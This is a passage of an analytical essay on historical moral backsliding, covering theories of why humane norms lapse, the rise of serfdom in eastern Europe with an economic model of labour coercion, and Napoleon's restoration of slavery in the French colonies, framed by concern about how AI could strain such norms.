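# Historical moral backsliding and the durability of humane values through an AI transition

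## What moral backsliding is and what might cause it

Public school teachers in Nazi Germany received a manual on the values they had to teach. One was the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, but teachers had to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades", which excluded Jews. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell take this example from the historian Claudia Koonz and treat it as a deliberate effort to disable an idea that helps people put themselves in a stranger's place.

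Moral backsliding is the loss, in law, practice or belief, of a humane norm that a society had adopted. A humane norm is a rule that protects people from enslavement, torture, killing, destitution or exclusion from political life. Governments have restored slavery after abolishing it, taken the vote from citizens who had been using it, and gone back to torture after banning it. Philosophers usually call this "moral regress" or "regression", the reverse of moral progress, and much of their argument about progress also applies to regress.

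The definition is narrower than "things getting morally worse". A state that never protected foreigners from enslavement does not backslide when it enslaves them. A drought that ruins farmers is a disaster, but no norm lapses unless somebody with a duty to relieve them abandons that duty. Philosophers dispute how much human agency regress requires. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer criticises Buchanan and Powell for refusing to count a change as moral progress unless people's moral capacities contributed to it. He points out that, by the same test, climate change could not count as regress, since nobody set out to cause it. This dispute matters less for norms than for welfare, because a norm lapses only when people repeal it, break it or stop believing in it.

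Backsliding can be identified one norm at a time, without judging a whole society. By contrast, *Moral Progress* (Musschenga and Meynen, 2021) counts a change as progress only if the later state is better overall than the earlier one and causally linked to it, so an architect who improves a design by random changes has not made progress. Overall improvement is hard to establish. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier, 2022) notes that philosophers disagree about whether a gain in one area counts as progress when it brings a loss in another.

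### Belief, law and practice

People can stop believing in a norm, legislators can repeal it, and officials or private citizens can stop observing it. Any of these can happen without the others. A country's interrogators may torture people even though torture is still illegal there and most citizens still find it abhorrent. Sauer similarly distinguishes better values from better compliance with values people already hold. Following the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, he suspects that most moral progress is better compliance. If so, many reversals are probably failures of compliance too, and anyone who looks only for changed opinions or repealed laws will miss them. For the people a norm protects, practice is what counts. Sauer remarks that nobody would see progress if everyone came to agree that slavery is abhorrent but the lives of the enslaved stayed the same.

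Moral beliefs can be hard to remove outright. Nazi propagandists portrayed Jews as plague-carrying rats, and the propagandists of the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell call such language a "back-handed tribute" to moral progress, because propagandists would not need it if their audience did not already think that human beings as such deserve some consideration. The propagandist leaves that belief in place and shrinks the group it covers. This moves people from inclusive morality, which gives full moral standing to people outside one's own group, to exclusive morality, which does not.

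A reversal is evidence about a norm's durability only if the norm was already settled, meaning that it was part of law or long practice and few people with power openly disputed it. Signs that a norm was settled include that courts enforced it against powerful people, governments of different parties left it in place, its former opponents had stopped asking for repeal, and those who broke it hid the fact or used a euphemism. These signs are better evidence than the date of a statute. A law that passed narrowly in an emergency, or that officials never applied in half the territory, was not settled.

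Sauer describes how harmful customs survive because each person wrongly believes that everyone else supports them, and how such a custom can collapse once a few people publicly object. The same could happen to a humane norm. If many people resented it but kept quiet, it could seem widely supported and still collapse quickly once a few of them spoke up.

### Whose standard

This report measures moral backsliding against today's humane norms and applies the same norms to every period. Doing so does not require proof that the norms are objectively true. Philosophers disagree about whether moral progress needs objective moral facts (Sauer thinks it does not), but who lost a protection, and who took it away, is the same on either view. A reader who thinks a particular norm was a mistake will call its loss a reform and can still use the history. Using today's norms also does not imply that all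 is well today. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that one can call the gains in women's rights progress and still criticise the inequalities that remain.

In *Précis*, a summary of her book on progress and regression, Rahel Jaeggi (2025) worries that if progress follows one fixed pattern, societies that don't fit it count as backward. Colonial powers justified violence and exploitation in those terms. She proposes judging how a society changes instead of where it ends up. In her example, a farming society suffers a drought, and the immediate problem is hunger. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no storehouses, it has a deeper problem, which is an inability to learn. On her account, regression is learning that has become blocked or gone into reverse.

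This lets her call Europe's turn to fascism a regression without ranking Europe against anywhere else. Her criterion is hard to apply to historical cases because historians can date the repeal of a law much more easily than the moment a society stopped learning. Another problem is that a regime could learn fast in the service of forced labour. Jaeggi would presumably reply that economic advances are not progress if they go badly for the people living under them, but she would then seem to be judging the content of the result again. The definition used here partly addresses her worry by comparing a society with its own earlier norms rather than with its neighbours, although the list of norms is still a modern one.

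### Threat and scarcity

Why a society gives up a settled norm depends on what sustained it, and there are three rival accounts of what sustains norms.

Buchanan and Powell hypothesise that people develop an exclusive morality when they detect signs that outsiders threaten them with violence, disease or competition for scarce resources. Without those signs, people can develop a more generous, inclusive morality. Buchanan and Powell compare this to the way some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect traces of predators in the water where they develop, because armour uses energy and slows them down. They concede that the human response may be a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Signs of threat were common in the conditions in which human beings evolved, so inclusive morality is a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only where people have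 left those conditions behind. Safety and plenty make it possible but don't guarantee it. Eighteenth-century Britain, where abolitionism took hold, also had high literacy, a free press and a government that responded to public opinion.

The evidence they offer is broad but mostly indirect. Large-scale condemnation of slavery roughly coincided with the rise in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Racist and xenophobic behaviour increases in severe downturns, distrust of outsiders grows in war zones and failed states, and epidemics make people favour harsh policies towards immigrants. They also cite experiments by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who has decided beforehand which splits to accept. If the proposed split isn't one of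 them, both get nothing. People from societies with developed markets divided the money much more fairly than people from societies without them. This is evidence against the idea that evolution made human hostility to strangers fixed, but a theory of backsliding also needs evidence that people who already treat strangers fairly stop doing so under threat, and the experiments don't show that.

Reversals also happen in countries that are neither starving nor under attack. Buchanan and Powell's second hypothesis, meant to explain these cases, is that believing in a threat is enough to cause a reversal. For early humans, mistaking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, while the opposite mistake meant only a missed chance to trade or make an ally. Evolution would therefore have favoured minds that err towards alarm. People readily conclude from one outsider's violence that the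 whole group is violent, but they do not generalise from one outsider's kindness in the same way. Leaders who stand to gain can exploit this bias by starting conflicts that make life harsher or by persuading people that life is already harsher. The belief in a threat can then become true, because a group that meets with hostility tends to return it.

Eugenics is their most detailed case, and it shows that people can come to see members of their own society as dangerous outsiders. Eugenicists in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries held that inherited defects caused poverty, crime and drunkenness, that people with these defects were having more children than everyone else, and that charity and the welfare state were making matters worse. They described this as an epidemic passing from parent to child, and they calculated how much wealth the "defectives" would consume. They reasoned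 that if civilisation was at stake, ordinary rights could be overridden, as they are under quarantine. Forced sterilisation followed from these premises, which were false but endorsed by respected experts.

The theory's weak point is that almost any reversal will seem to confirm it if imagined threats count as well as real ones, since those who take rights away nearly always allege some danger. Buchanan and Powell do not claim to give sufficient conditions for regression. They also reject the demand that a single observation be able to refute their model, and ask instead whether it adds to what people can explain. Timing offers a better test, because an alarm that spread before anyone moved against the norm supports the theory more than one that the norm's opponents supplied afterwards as an excuse. Sauer thinks the account is largely correct, but only for the type of regress in which fewer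 people count morally.

### How a society gets its living

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the archaeologist Ian Morris argues that the way a society captures energy shapes its values. On a dig in northern Greece in 1982, he saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris uses his theory to explain both the answer and his own surprise at it. Foragers, who live from wild plants and animals, tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn coal, oil and gas value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Connor Pitetti's (2017) review of the book describes the mechanism: communities whose values suit farming are more likely to survive than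 others, so nearly all farming societies eventually share those values.

On this view humane norms last as long as they are useful, and Morris expects people to abandon today's values, perhaps fairly soon, when a new source of energy makes those values unhelpful. His account already includes one enormous loss, the decline of equality when foragers became farmers. Sauer tells the same story but puts more emphasis on force. He describes early states as living on coerced labour and grain taxes, and often exterminating people who refused to join. If that is right, values can spread by conquest even when they are useless to most of the people who live under them.

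Sauer also doubts that the three value systems differ as deeply as Morris suggests, since every society values equality to some degree and tolerates some hierarchy, and energy only changes the balance between them. The bigger difficulty for the study of backsliding is that Morris is explaining changes over some twenty thousand years, whereas France restored slavery in its colonies in 1802, eight years after abolishing it, with no new source of energy in between. A materialist can still argue that smaller economic shifts, such as a new export crop or a shortage of workers, change values faster. The political scientist Christian Welzel, on whom Sauer draws, has a version of the materialist argument that fits shorter periods. He argues that when ordinary people have money, education and connections, they come to value freedom and act together to get it, and rulers find it hard to refuse. This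 implies that their freedoms would be less safe if they lost those resources.

### Institutions and argument

The remaining account emphasizes courts, laws, schools, assemblies and the arguments that people conduct through them. Sauer, who holds the optimistic view that social change leans towards moral improvement, argues that institutions preserve moral gains because individual minds are too easily swayed by circumstances and each generation has to learn its morality again almost from the start. Someone who has never thought about why slavery is wrong still grows up in a country where nobody can register a human being as property. Sauer admits that the evidence does not cleanly separate the effects of institutions from those of attitudes. Unequal structures might well keep women at a disadvantage even if sexist attitudes vanished overnight, but those attitudes, if they remained, might also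 bring the structures back after they were removed.

Argument matters because it is how people come to build such institutions and later defend them. In a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan describes morality as the giving and taking of reasons among equals, and says tribalism refuses this exchange by treating outsiders as people who cannot reason. British abolitionists countered that view by arranging speaking tours and publications in which freed Africans showed the public that they could reason. They also had to show that abolition could work, because most of the world's labour was then coerced in some way and many people thought production would collapse without compulsion. Sauer reports that comparisons of sugar output between enslaved workers in Cuba and free workers in Jamaica gave abolitionists evidence that production need not collapse.

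An institution that preserves a humane norm under one government can spread the opposite norm when another takes control. The Nazi state used public schools, and children's trust in their teachers, to narrow the scope of the Golden Rule. The case for relying on institutions is therefore only as strong as the safeguards against their capture.

The three accounts differ most in what they would lead a historian to look for in the years before a reversal.

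| What holds the norm up | What should come before its loss | What would count against the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and plenty (Buchanan and Powell) | War, epidemic or slump, or a campaign by people who gain from the fear of one | A norm lost in secure, prosperous years with no alarm about any group |
| Usefulness to the way people get their living (Morris) | An economic change that makes the norm costlier to keep | A norm that falls without such a change, or outlives one |
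| Institutions and argument (Sauer) | The capture, closure or bypassing of courts, assemblies, schools and the press | A norm lost while all of these still work freely |

A single case of moral backsliding can have more than one cause. A landowner who profits from forced labour has a motive to spread fear of the people he forces to work, and to get his friends appointed as judges. In such cases, the order of events and who paid for what are better evidence of the causes than the reasons people gave at the time.

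### The questions to ask of each case

Six questions make the historical cases comparable.

1. How settled was the norm? The loss of a rule that was ten years old and widely resented shows little about the fate of one that is two centuries old.
2. Who gained from its loss, and was the gain in money, land, office or votes?
3. How did they undo it? They may have repealed the law, ignored it, reinterpreted it, or declared that some people had never come under it.
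4. How fast did it go? A change over centuries suggests economic pressure, while one that takes a few months points to a crisis or a seizure of power.
5. Who resisted, and what could they withhold or threaten? Resisters may have had the vote, their labour, weapons or somewhere else to go, and some had only their arguments.
6. What ended the reversal, if anything did? If it took a lost war or a revolt, the society did not correct itself by persuasion, and the institutional account has some explaining to do.

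Artificial intelligence might strain humane norms through labour substitution, in which machines or AI do work that previously needed people. Employers and rulers could then have less reason to bargain with those people. AI might also strain these norms by concentrating power, so that fewer people control force, law or wealth, with fewer checks on them.

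## Eastern Europe, 1450–1650: free peasants become serfs

In 1400 most peasants in Poland and Brandenburg could leave their landlord once they had settled what they owed him. By 1650 most peasants there, and in Russia, Bohemia and Estonia, had become serfs. They farmed plots of their own but owed the landlord unpaid labour and needed his permission to move away, and often to marry. Historians call this the "second serfdom" because it developed east of the river Elbe while the older serfdom of western Europe was dying out.

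### How peasants lost the right to leave

Peasants had earlier gained their freedoms largely because land was empty. Between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, lords in the east attracted settlers by offering good terms, commonly a hereditary farm, a fixed rent and a few years free of dues. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, a new village received a charter that fixed the number and size of its farms. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes how the landlord negotiated this charter with the settlers and their agent. Estonians came under foreign rule by conquest, but at first they also kept their land and their freedom to move. According to *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023), an Estonian household then owed about two days of labour a week, plus a tithe and taxes.

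Landlords took these freedoms away piece by piece, mostly through assemblies they sat in. In Bohemia, where some labour dues existed by 1350, the crown and parliament passed laws between 1450 and 1500 that let landlords demand more labour and restrict migration. The Polish parliament at Piotrków ruled in 1496 that only one peasant a year could leave each village without the lord's consent. In 1520 it set a minimum of one day's labour a week for each full-sized peasant farm, and within a century many lords were demanding several days. In Brandenburg the decisive document came only in 1653, when the elector Frederick William confirmed the nobles' powers over their serfs in return for money for a standing army, and peasants who claimed to be free now had to prove it.

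Russia's rulers went furthest. The law code of 1497 allowed peasants to leave only in the two weeks around St George's Day in late November, after the harvest, and only if they paid a fee. From the 1580s the tsars declared "forbidden years" in which peasants could not leave even then. A decree of 1597 gave landlords five years to reclaim a runaway. The code of 1649 abolished that time limit, so a peasant who had fled twenty years earlier could be sent back. The code also bound his children to the estate.

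There is little evidence of what people believed about these changes, because few peasants could write, and landlords, courts and tax officials produced most of the surviving records. Peasants' actions are better documented. They fled, went to court over dues that broke with custom, and sometimes revolted, as Estonians did in 1558 on the grounds that their lords had failed to protect them from a Russian invasion. This suggests that many peasants thought they had a right to the older terms. It doesn't show that landlords had ever thought so, and a lord who let his tenants leave in 1400 may only have lacked the means to stop them. The case therefore mainly shows a loss of legal status. Custom and charters supported the right to leave, but it was less secure than it looked because the people with most to gain from ending it also had the most influence over the law.

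### Domar, Brenner and the Black Death

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar proposed that bondage arises where labour is scarce and land plentiful. Landowners there have to compete for workers, which pushes wages up until a worker earns nearly everything his labour adds to the harvest. If landowners can stop workers from moving, they no longer have to compete and can keep more of the harvest. Where people are plentiful and land is scarce, wages are close to subsistence anyway, so tying workers down gains the landowner little. Domar's examples included slavery in thinly populated parts of the Americas and serfdom in Russia, where conquest in the seventeenth century added land faster than people.

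But western Europe also ran short of labour. The Black Death of 1346–1353 killed a large part of the population across the continent, and serfdom in the west then declined. The historian Michael Postan had already argued that scarcity helped peasants in England because they could move to vacant farms or find work in towns. English landowners resisted. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but it could not for long keep employers from outbidding one another.

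In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner drew the stronger conclusion that population could not explain serfdom at all. Because the same shock freed peasants in one region and was followed by enserfment in another, he attributed serfdom to the struggle between lords and peasants and to how well each side could organise. Even within the east, Domar's explanation has a difficulty, since lords in the thirteenth century were also short of labour but offered settlers generous terms.

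Domar said that labour scarcity would produce bondage only if the political authorities sided with landowners. Klein and colleagues point out that comparing countries with different politics therefore can't refute him. But his theory is still incomplete, because it leaves out how scarcity affects workers' own bargaining position.

### A model with both effects

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) combine the two arguments in one model of labour coercion, which means getting work from people by force or legal compulsion instead of by pay they are free to refuse. Much in the model depends on the worker's outside option, the best alternative he has if he leaves his master.

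A landlord with a worker on his estate first decides how much to spend on "guns", the model's term for guards, a friendly court and anything else that deters the worker from running away. He then offers the worker terms. If the worker runs, he gets his outside option *u* minus the harm *g* that the guns can do him. If he stays, he chooses how hard to work. His effort *a* is the probability that the harvest succeeds, and it lowers his payoff by *c*(*a*). The landlord pays a wage only after a good harvest and can punish the worker after a bad one. A good harvest yields one unit of grain, which sells at price *P*.

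To get effort *a* from a worker who could run instead, the landlord must promise a wage after a good harvest of

*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *u* − *g*,

where *c*′(*a*) is the cost of a little more effort. Each extra unit of guns cuts this wage by one unit. But the landlord pays it only when the harvest succeeds, so the saving is worth *a* to him on average, and he keeps adding guns until the next unit costs more than *a*. Coercion and effort therefore rise together.

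Two results follow. If the price of grain rises, effort is worth more to the landlord, so he demands more of it and buys more guns. This is Domar's effect. If the worker's outside option improves, one might expect the landlord to respond with more force, but in the model he uses less. A worker with somewhere to go is expensive to drive hard, so the landlord settles for less effort, pays the wage less often and gains less from pushing it down. This is Postan's effect. (A landlord with no use for the worker's effort would have no reason to coerce him, or to pay him.)

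A fall in population sets off both. Fewer workers grow less grain, which raises its price, and fewer workers also means higher wages in the towns. For small changes, Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion increases if the direct effect on the price of the harvest is larger than the direct effect on the outside option, and decreases if it is smaller. In symbols, let *L* be the number of workers, *Q* the output of each, *P*(*QL*) the price when total output is *QL*, and *v*(*L*) the wage outside the landlords' reach. Losing workers increases coercion when

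−*Q* · *P*′(*QL*) > −*v*′(*L*).

An invented example shows the size of the swing. Let effort cost the worker 10(−ln(1 − *a*) − *a*), which climbs without limit as success becomes certain, and let guns cost the landlord *g*²/30. The next unit of guns then costs *g*/15, so he chooses *g* = 15*a*. His most profitable level of effort solves

*P* − *u* = 10(−ln(1 − *a*) + *a*/(1 − *a*)) − 15*a*,

so only the gap between the price and the outside option matters. Suppose that a plague raises the price from 12 to 16. In one country there are no towns to flee to and the outside option stays at 2. In the other, towns compete for the survivors and it rises to 8.

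| | Price | Outside option | Effort | Coercion | Wage after a good harvest | Worker's overall position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the plague | 12 | 2 | 0.51 | 7.7 | 1.5 | −5.7 |
| After it, no towns | 16 | 2 | 0.58 | 8.7 | 2.0 | −6.7 |
| After it, with towns | 16 | 8 | 0.47 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 1.0 |

The last column is the worker's outside option minus coercion, and a negative figure means he is worse off than with no work and no pay. Without towns, his wage rises but he is worse off because he works harder under a heavier threat, so rising pay is poor evidence that workers are becoming freer.

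Landlords also make one another's coercion more effective. A runaway may escape to a town, or he may end up with another landlord who has guns of his own. If half of all runaways end up with another landlord, each unit of coercion on other estates lowers every worker's outside option by one unit, which makes it profitable to coerce him more.

The model could explain Brenner's puzzle if the plague improved western peasants' alternatives by more than it raised the price of grain, while the reverse happened in the east. Eastern towns were few and weak, and population fell there while western Europe was buying eastern grain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this only as a plausible reading, and they do not measure either effect. The prediction also depends on when landlords buy their guns. In a variant where they have to buy them before they know whether they will have any workers, scarcity makes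 coercion less attractive, because the guns may go unused.

### Evidence from Bohemia and Estonia

Countries differed in their laws and rulers as well as their populations, so comparing them can't settle the matter. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in the first version of *Was Domar Right?*, compared villages within Bohemia, all under the same laws. They took the labour dues of 11,349 villages from a 1757 tax register, for which officials had checked the landlords' returns in several stages. The average village had about 13 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week, roughly two days per household. Sixteen per cent of villages owed none, usually because of centuries-old privileges.

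Villages with more land per household owed more labour. In about three quarters of them, 10 per cent more land per household went with 2 to 3.4 per cent more days of human labour. When Klein and Ogilvie also counted the work of the serfs' draft animals, the increase was 5 to 10 per cent in nearly all villages. They suggest this is because animals were harder to hide from the landlord than people, and towns had less use for them. The relationship weakened where land was most abundant, probably because the few serfs in those villages needed nearly all their labour to feed themselves.

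Being near a town made almost no difference in Bohemia. But Bohemia is a good test only of what happens without strong towns, so this result doesn't count against the idea that strong towns freed peasants. Outside Prague, even the royal towns, the largest type, averaged only about 1,300 inhabitants. In the Austrian lands that included Bohemia, 3 to 4 per cent of people lived in towns of more than 5,000, compared with 17 to 19 per cent in the parts of Europe without serfdom. Serfs also needed permission to move to a town off the estate, and townspeople used their privileges to suppress competition from rural crafts. In principle, towns could have helped landlords and serfs equally, so that the effects cancelled out, but Klein and Ogilvie think it more likely that the towns were too weak to do much for either.

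Villages with more land per household might have differed in other ways that led landlords to demand more labour. Klein and colleagues therefore matched 5,199 of the villages to a register from 1654 and used only the part of the 1757 variation in land that the older figures predicted. The estimated effect of land on labour dues became larger. The method works only if no hidden difference between villages was already affecting both land and labour dues before 1654, which nobody can check. They also stopped basing their test on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because the data needed to measure its two effects separately across countries have not survived. They establish that the net effect of labour scarcity in Bohemia was more coercion.

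Raster's evidence from Estonia is closer to an experiment. Plague struck there in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12, and the last outbreak killed more than half the population. Losses ranged from none of a manor's serfs to all of them. Within a county, nothing Raster could measure about a manor beforehand, such as its soil, labour dues or distance from a road, predicted how many would die. He compared these losses with labour dues, using manor registers of what each household owed. He measured the dues in days of labour per week for each *Haken*, a unit of about six hectares of suitable land.

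After all three plagues, manors that had lost more people demanded more labour. A manor whose loss was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between manors) larger than another's demanded about 0.2 more days after the first plague, when the average was 7, and about half a day more after the second, when the average was 24. After the plague of 1710–12, the difference was about 2 days on an average of 27. When Raster uses recorded plague deaths to isolate the population loss caused by the plague, this estimate rises to about 5 days but is very imprecise.

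Average labour dues more than tripled between 1638 and 1688, though the true rise may have been smaller because the registers for those years cover different sets of manors. Differences in plague losses account for very little of the variation between manors in either year. Labour scarcity helps to explain the differences between neighbouring lords, but it is much less clear that it explains why nearly all lords demanded so much more than their grandfathers had.

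### Landlords and the state

Power probably explains a good part of that general rise. When labour is scarce, each landlord has a reason to want serfdom, because he gains if his neighbours return his runaways, but he also gains by keeping theirs. With only an informal agreement, landlords would soon have been bidding against one another for workers, as English employers did after 1351. According to Klein and colleagues, the Bohemian state solved this problem by obliging landlords to return and punish one another's runaways.

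Rulers had their own reasons to cooperate with the landlords. In Bohemia, serfs paid most of the taxes and supplied most of the recruits, so the crown had some interest in protecting them from their lords. But it had hardly any officials in the countryside and relied on the landlords to collect the taxes and pick the soldiers. When serfs rose in 1680, the state sent troops to help the landlords and offered the serfs concessions that did little. The elector of Brandenburg's bargain of 1653 followed the same logic.

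In Estonia, a distant ruler's disapproval of serfdom did little to help the serfs. The landlords were Baltic Germans, descendants of the crusaders, and they made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the population in the late seventeenth century. They acted as judges on their own manors, controlled access to the towns and helped one another to recover runaways. Their serfs spoke a different language, which made fugitives easy to recognise. Sweden took the north in 1561 and the rest later. Its kings disliked serfdom, which did not exist in Sweden itself, and in the seventeenth century the crown confiscated a large share of the manors. But Baltic Germans went on running many of them, and Raster finds no sign that the serfs' conditions improved. Plans for abolition failed, and when Russia conquered the country in 1710, it returned the confiscated manors and left the landlords to govern themselves.

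This makes Domar and Brenner easier to reconcile than their followers supposed. Politics decided whether landlords could bind peasants to the land, and Brenner was right that population cannot explain that. Once they could, labour scarcity affected how much work they demanded. Scarcity may also have made them lobby harder for the laws that bound peasants, but the Bohemian and Estonian figures come from long after those laws, so they are not evidence of this. Morris's theory that values follow the way a society captures energy does not help much here, since peasants on both sides of the Elbe lived by farming and met opposite fates.

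### How serfdom ended

Serfdom lasted for centuries. Prussia, the state that grew out of Brandenburg, abolished personal serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed its army. The emperor Joseph II formally abolished it in Bohemia in 1781, but peasants there still owed labour to their landlords until the revolutions of 1848. Russia emancipated its serfs in 1861, five years after its defeat in the Crimean War.

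In Estonia, the landlords' own assembly voted to abolish serfdom, in 1816 in the northern province and in 1819 in the southern one. Enlightenment ideas may have helped persuade them. Young scholars from Germany had brought these ideas, and some worked among Estonians as pastors and learned their language. But serf revolts had come first, landlords generally agreed that farming needed reform, and the terms suited them. Former serfs could now move if they registered with the police, and could own land, though few could afford it. Labour dues remained legal until 1849 in the south and 1856 in the north. Landlords evicted many peasants, and living standards fell for decades.

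Even so, former serfs benefited from the right to leave. Using the police registers, Raster finds that those who changed manors went, on average, to places that demanded 2.3 fewer days of labour a week per *Haken*. Serfdom's harm continued after it was abolished. *The Slow Road from Serfdom* (Buggle and Nafziger, 2021) estimates that in the former Russian Empire, households today spend up to 17 per cent less where the historical extent of serfdom was 25 percentage points higher.

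## The French colonies, 1794–1802: slavery abolished and restored

In the French colony of Guadeloupe, Napoleon Bonaparte's officers returned free people to slavery in about a year, after his government had publicly promised to leave them free. Landlords in eastern Europe had taken about two centuries to bind their peasants to the land.

Just before the French Revolution, some 800,000 enslaved people made up about nine-tenths of the population of the French colonies, according to Éduscol's *Le rétablissement de l'esclavage* (2021), a briefing from the French education ministry. Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was the richest colony and grew about half the world's coffee and a third of its sugar.

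### The abolition of 1794

Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue rose in 1791. Two years later, with the revolt continuing and France at war with Britain and Spain, the French commissioners there, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, proclaimed emancipation. The National Convention, the revolutionary parliament in Paris, was suspicious of the first news of this, according to World History Commons. Then, on 4 February 1794, three delegates from the colony (one Black, one white, one of mixed race) explained the situation, and the deputies promptly voted to abolish slavery in all the colonies without offering the planters compensation.

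The vote also brought France soldiers. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who had been fighting the French, changed sides when he heard of it. By 1800 he controlled all of Saint-Domingue, with an army of about 20,000.

The decree took effect in Saint-Domingue, Guadeloupe and Guiana. Britain occupied Martinique, Saint Lucia and Tobago with the help of royalist planters, and kept slavery there. In the Indian Ocean, the planters of Réunion and Île de France (now Mauritius) refused to apply the decree and threatened to break with France. Wanquet's *A pro-slavery Jacobin, Benoît Gouly* describes an ally they had in Paris, a deputy for Île de France who seemed to approve of abolition but used every argument he could find to delay it, including that Black people would be the first to suffer if it was rushed.

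Abolition showed some signs of becoming a settled norm. Successive governments kept it for eight years, the constitutions of 1793 and 1795 both prohibited slavery, and a law of 1798 reinforced the decree. Even some former planters thought it was too late to go back. *Napoléon voulait-il rétablir l'esclavage en Haïti ?* (Girard, 2011) reports that one of them, Charles Malenfant, warned that restoring slavery in Saint-Domingue would mean exterminating its Black population. But his warning was about the force that restoration would require. A planter who stopped asking for repeal because Louverture had an army had not accepted the norm, and in the Indian Ocean colonies nobody had ever enforced abolition against the planters.

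Freedom was also limited where it existed. Plantation output fell steeply after emancipation, and the commissioners soon restricted what former slaves could do. These "cultivators" had a right to pay and could change plantations when a contract ended, but they could not move to a town or farm a plot of their own. Louverture, who had acquired plantations himself, cut their pay and tied them to one plantation for life. His general Jean-Jacques Dessalines punished unwilling workers very harshly. The system resembled east European serfdom, and the cultivators revolted against it in 1801. The abolitionist Victor Schoelcher later called it disguised slavery, although the cultivators were not anyone's property.

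### Bonaparte's promises

Bonaparte seized power in November 1799 and ruled as First Consul. That December his government assured the people of Saint-Domingue that "the sacred principles of the liberty and equality of the blacks" would never change. But his new constitution placed the colonies under "special laws" and, unlike the previous two, had no declaration of rights forbidding slavery. Economists would call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the person making it will later have reason to break it. Bonaparte asked Louverture to sew onto his regiments' flags a reminder that only the French people recognised Black freedom. Louverture refused because, according to Girard, he preferred to keep people in doubt about Bonaparte's intentions.

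Bonaparte was fairly open that his support was conditional. He said he would govern people as most of them wished, which meant speaking of freedom in Saint-Domingue and confirming slavery in Île de France. In 1800 he told his Council of State that free Black workers might make less sugar but would serve France as soldiers when it needed them. In March 1801 he signed a letter promoting Louverture to captain-general but never sent it, and by May he was assembling troops to remove Louverture.

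Girard attributes the change to strategy. Louverture had arrested France's representative, occupied the Spanish part of the island against orders, and negotiated with Britain and the United States on his own. In July 1801 he issued a constitution that made him governor for life. Bonaparte could do little about this while the British navy controlled the Atlantic. Britain and France signed preliminary peace terms in October, and in December a fleet sailed with more than 20,000 soldiers under Bonaparte's brother-in-law, Victoire Leclerc. Britain, Spain and the United States let it pass because they feared their own slaves might follow Saint-Domingue's example.

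Historians disagree about how much the planters' lobby mattered. Goncharova (2021), in *The Counter-Revolution of 1802 in the French Colonies*, names powerful opponents of abolition around Bonaparte, including the second consul, Cambacérès, the foreign minister, Talleyrand, and the minister for the navy and colonies, Denis Decrès. Girard points out that the exiled planters disagreed with one another, that police minister Joseph Fouché argued against restoring slavery, and that Admiral Laurent Truguet sent Bonaparte four reports against it. It seems to him that nobody ever read the planters' own memoranda. His argument is convincing about the decision to send the fleet, which Louverture's defiance and the peace explain well enough, but less convincing about slavery, because Decrès ran the ministry that carried out colonial policy and had no need to petition anybody.

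### The law of 20 May 1802

In January 1802 Bonaparte purged twenty liberal members from the Tribunate, the chamber that debated bills. In March the Treaty of Amiens made peace with Britain and returned Martinique, Saint Lucia and Tobago to France. The government then proposed a law of four short articles. It provided that slavery "shall be maintained" in the returned colonies, and in the French colonies beyond the Cape of Good Hope, under the rules in force before 1789. The slave trade to all these places would resume, and for ten years the government could regulate every colony by its own orders, "notwithstanding all previous laws".

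The Tribunate approved the bill by 54 votes to 27. In the Legislative Body, which had the final vote, about a hundred members opposed it, according to Fondation Napoléon's *Le rétablissement de l’esclavage par Napoléon*. That is a lot of opposition under a regime that had just expelled its critics. If all twenty expelled tribunes would have voted no, and all their replacements voted yes, the Tribunate would have rejected the bill by 47 to 34 without the purge. This is an extreme assumption, and the Legislative Body could have passed the law anyway.

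### Guadeloupe and Guiana

Guadeloupe was harder for the government because abolition had taken effect there and the colony had expelled its governor, Lacrosse, in November 1801. General Antoine Richepance landed in May 1802 with about 3,600 men and promised not to touch anyone's freedom. Louis Delgrès, an officer of colour, had already issued a proclamation against those who wanted to see Black people only in chains, although he seemed to blame Bonaparte's agents rather than Bonaparte. Richepance's troops defeated Delgrès's force and surrounded his last 300 men, who blew themselves up with barrels of gunpowder.

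Richepance then brought slavery back in stages, without using the word. In May and June he ordered labourers back to the estates and let owners reclaim them. On 17 July he reserved French citizenship for whites, abolished wages and allowed masters to use the whip. Notaries were avoiding the word "sale", so when a man named Chalvet received 6,100 livres from a free man of colour the next day, he "withdrew" his rights over a woman called Charlotte and her four children.

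Bonaparte had signed his own order in Paris on 16 July, stating that the laws of 1789 would again govern Guadeloupe, as they did Martinique. Historians often confused it with Richepance's order until Niort and Richard (2009), in *A propos de la découverte de l’arrêté consulaire du 16 juillet 1802*, reported finding the signed original in the French national archives. With it was a draft whose title openly mentions the restoration of slavery. The draft also called for publication in the official bulletin of laws. The final version omits this instruction, and Bonaparte noted in the margin that it should go to the colonial minister "and to him alone". The bulletin did print a minor order of the same date, which let the hospitals of one town accept a legacy of 300 livres.

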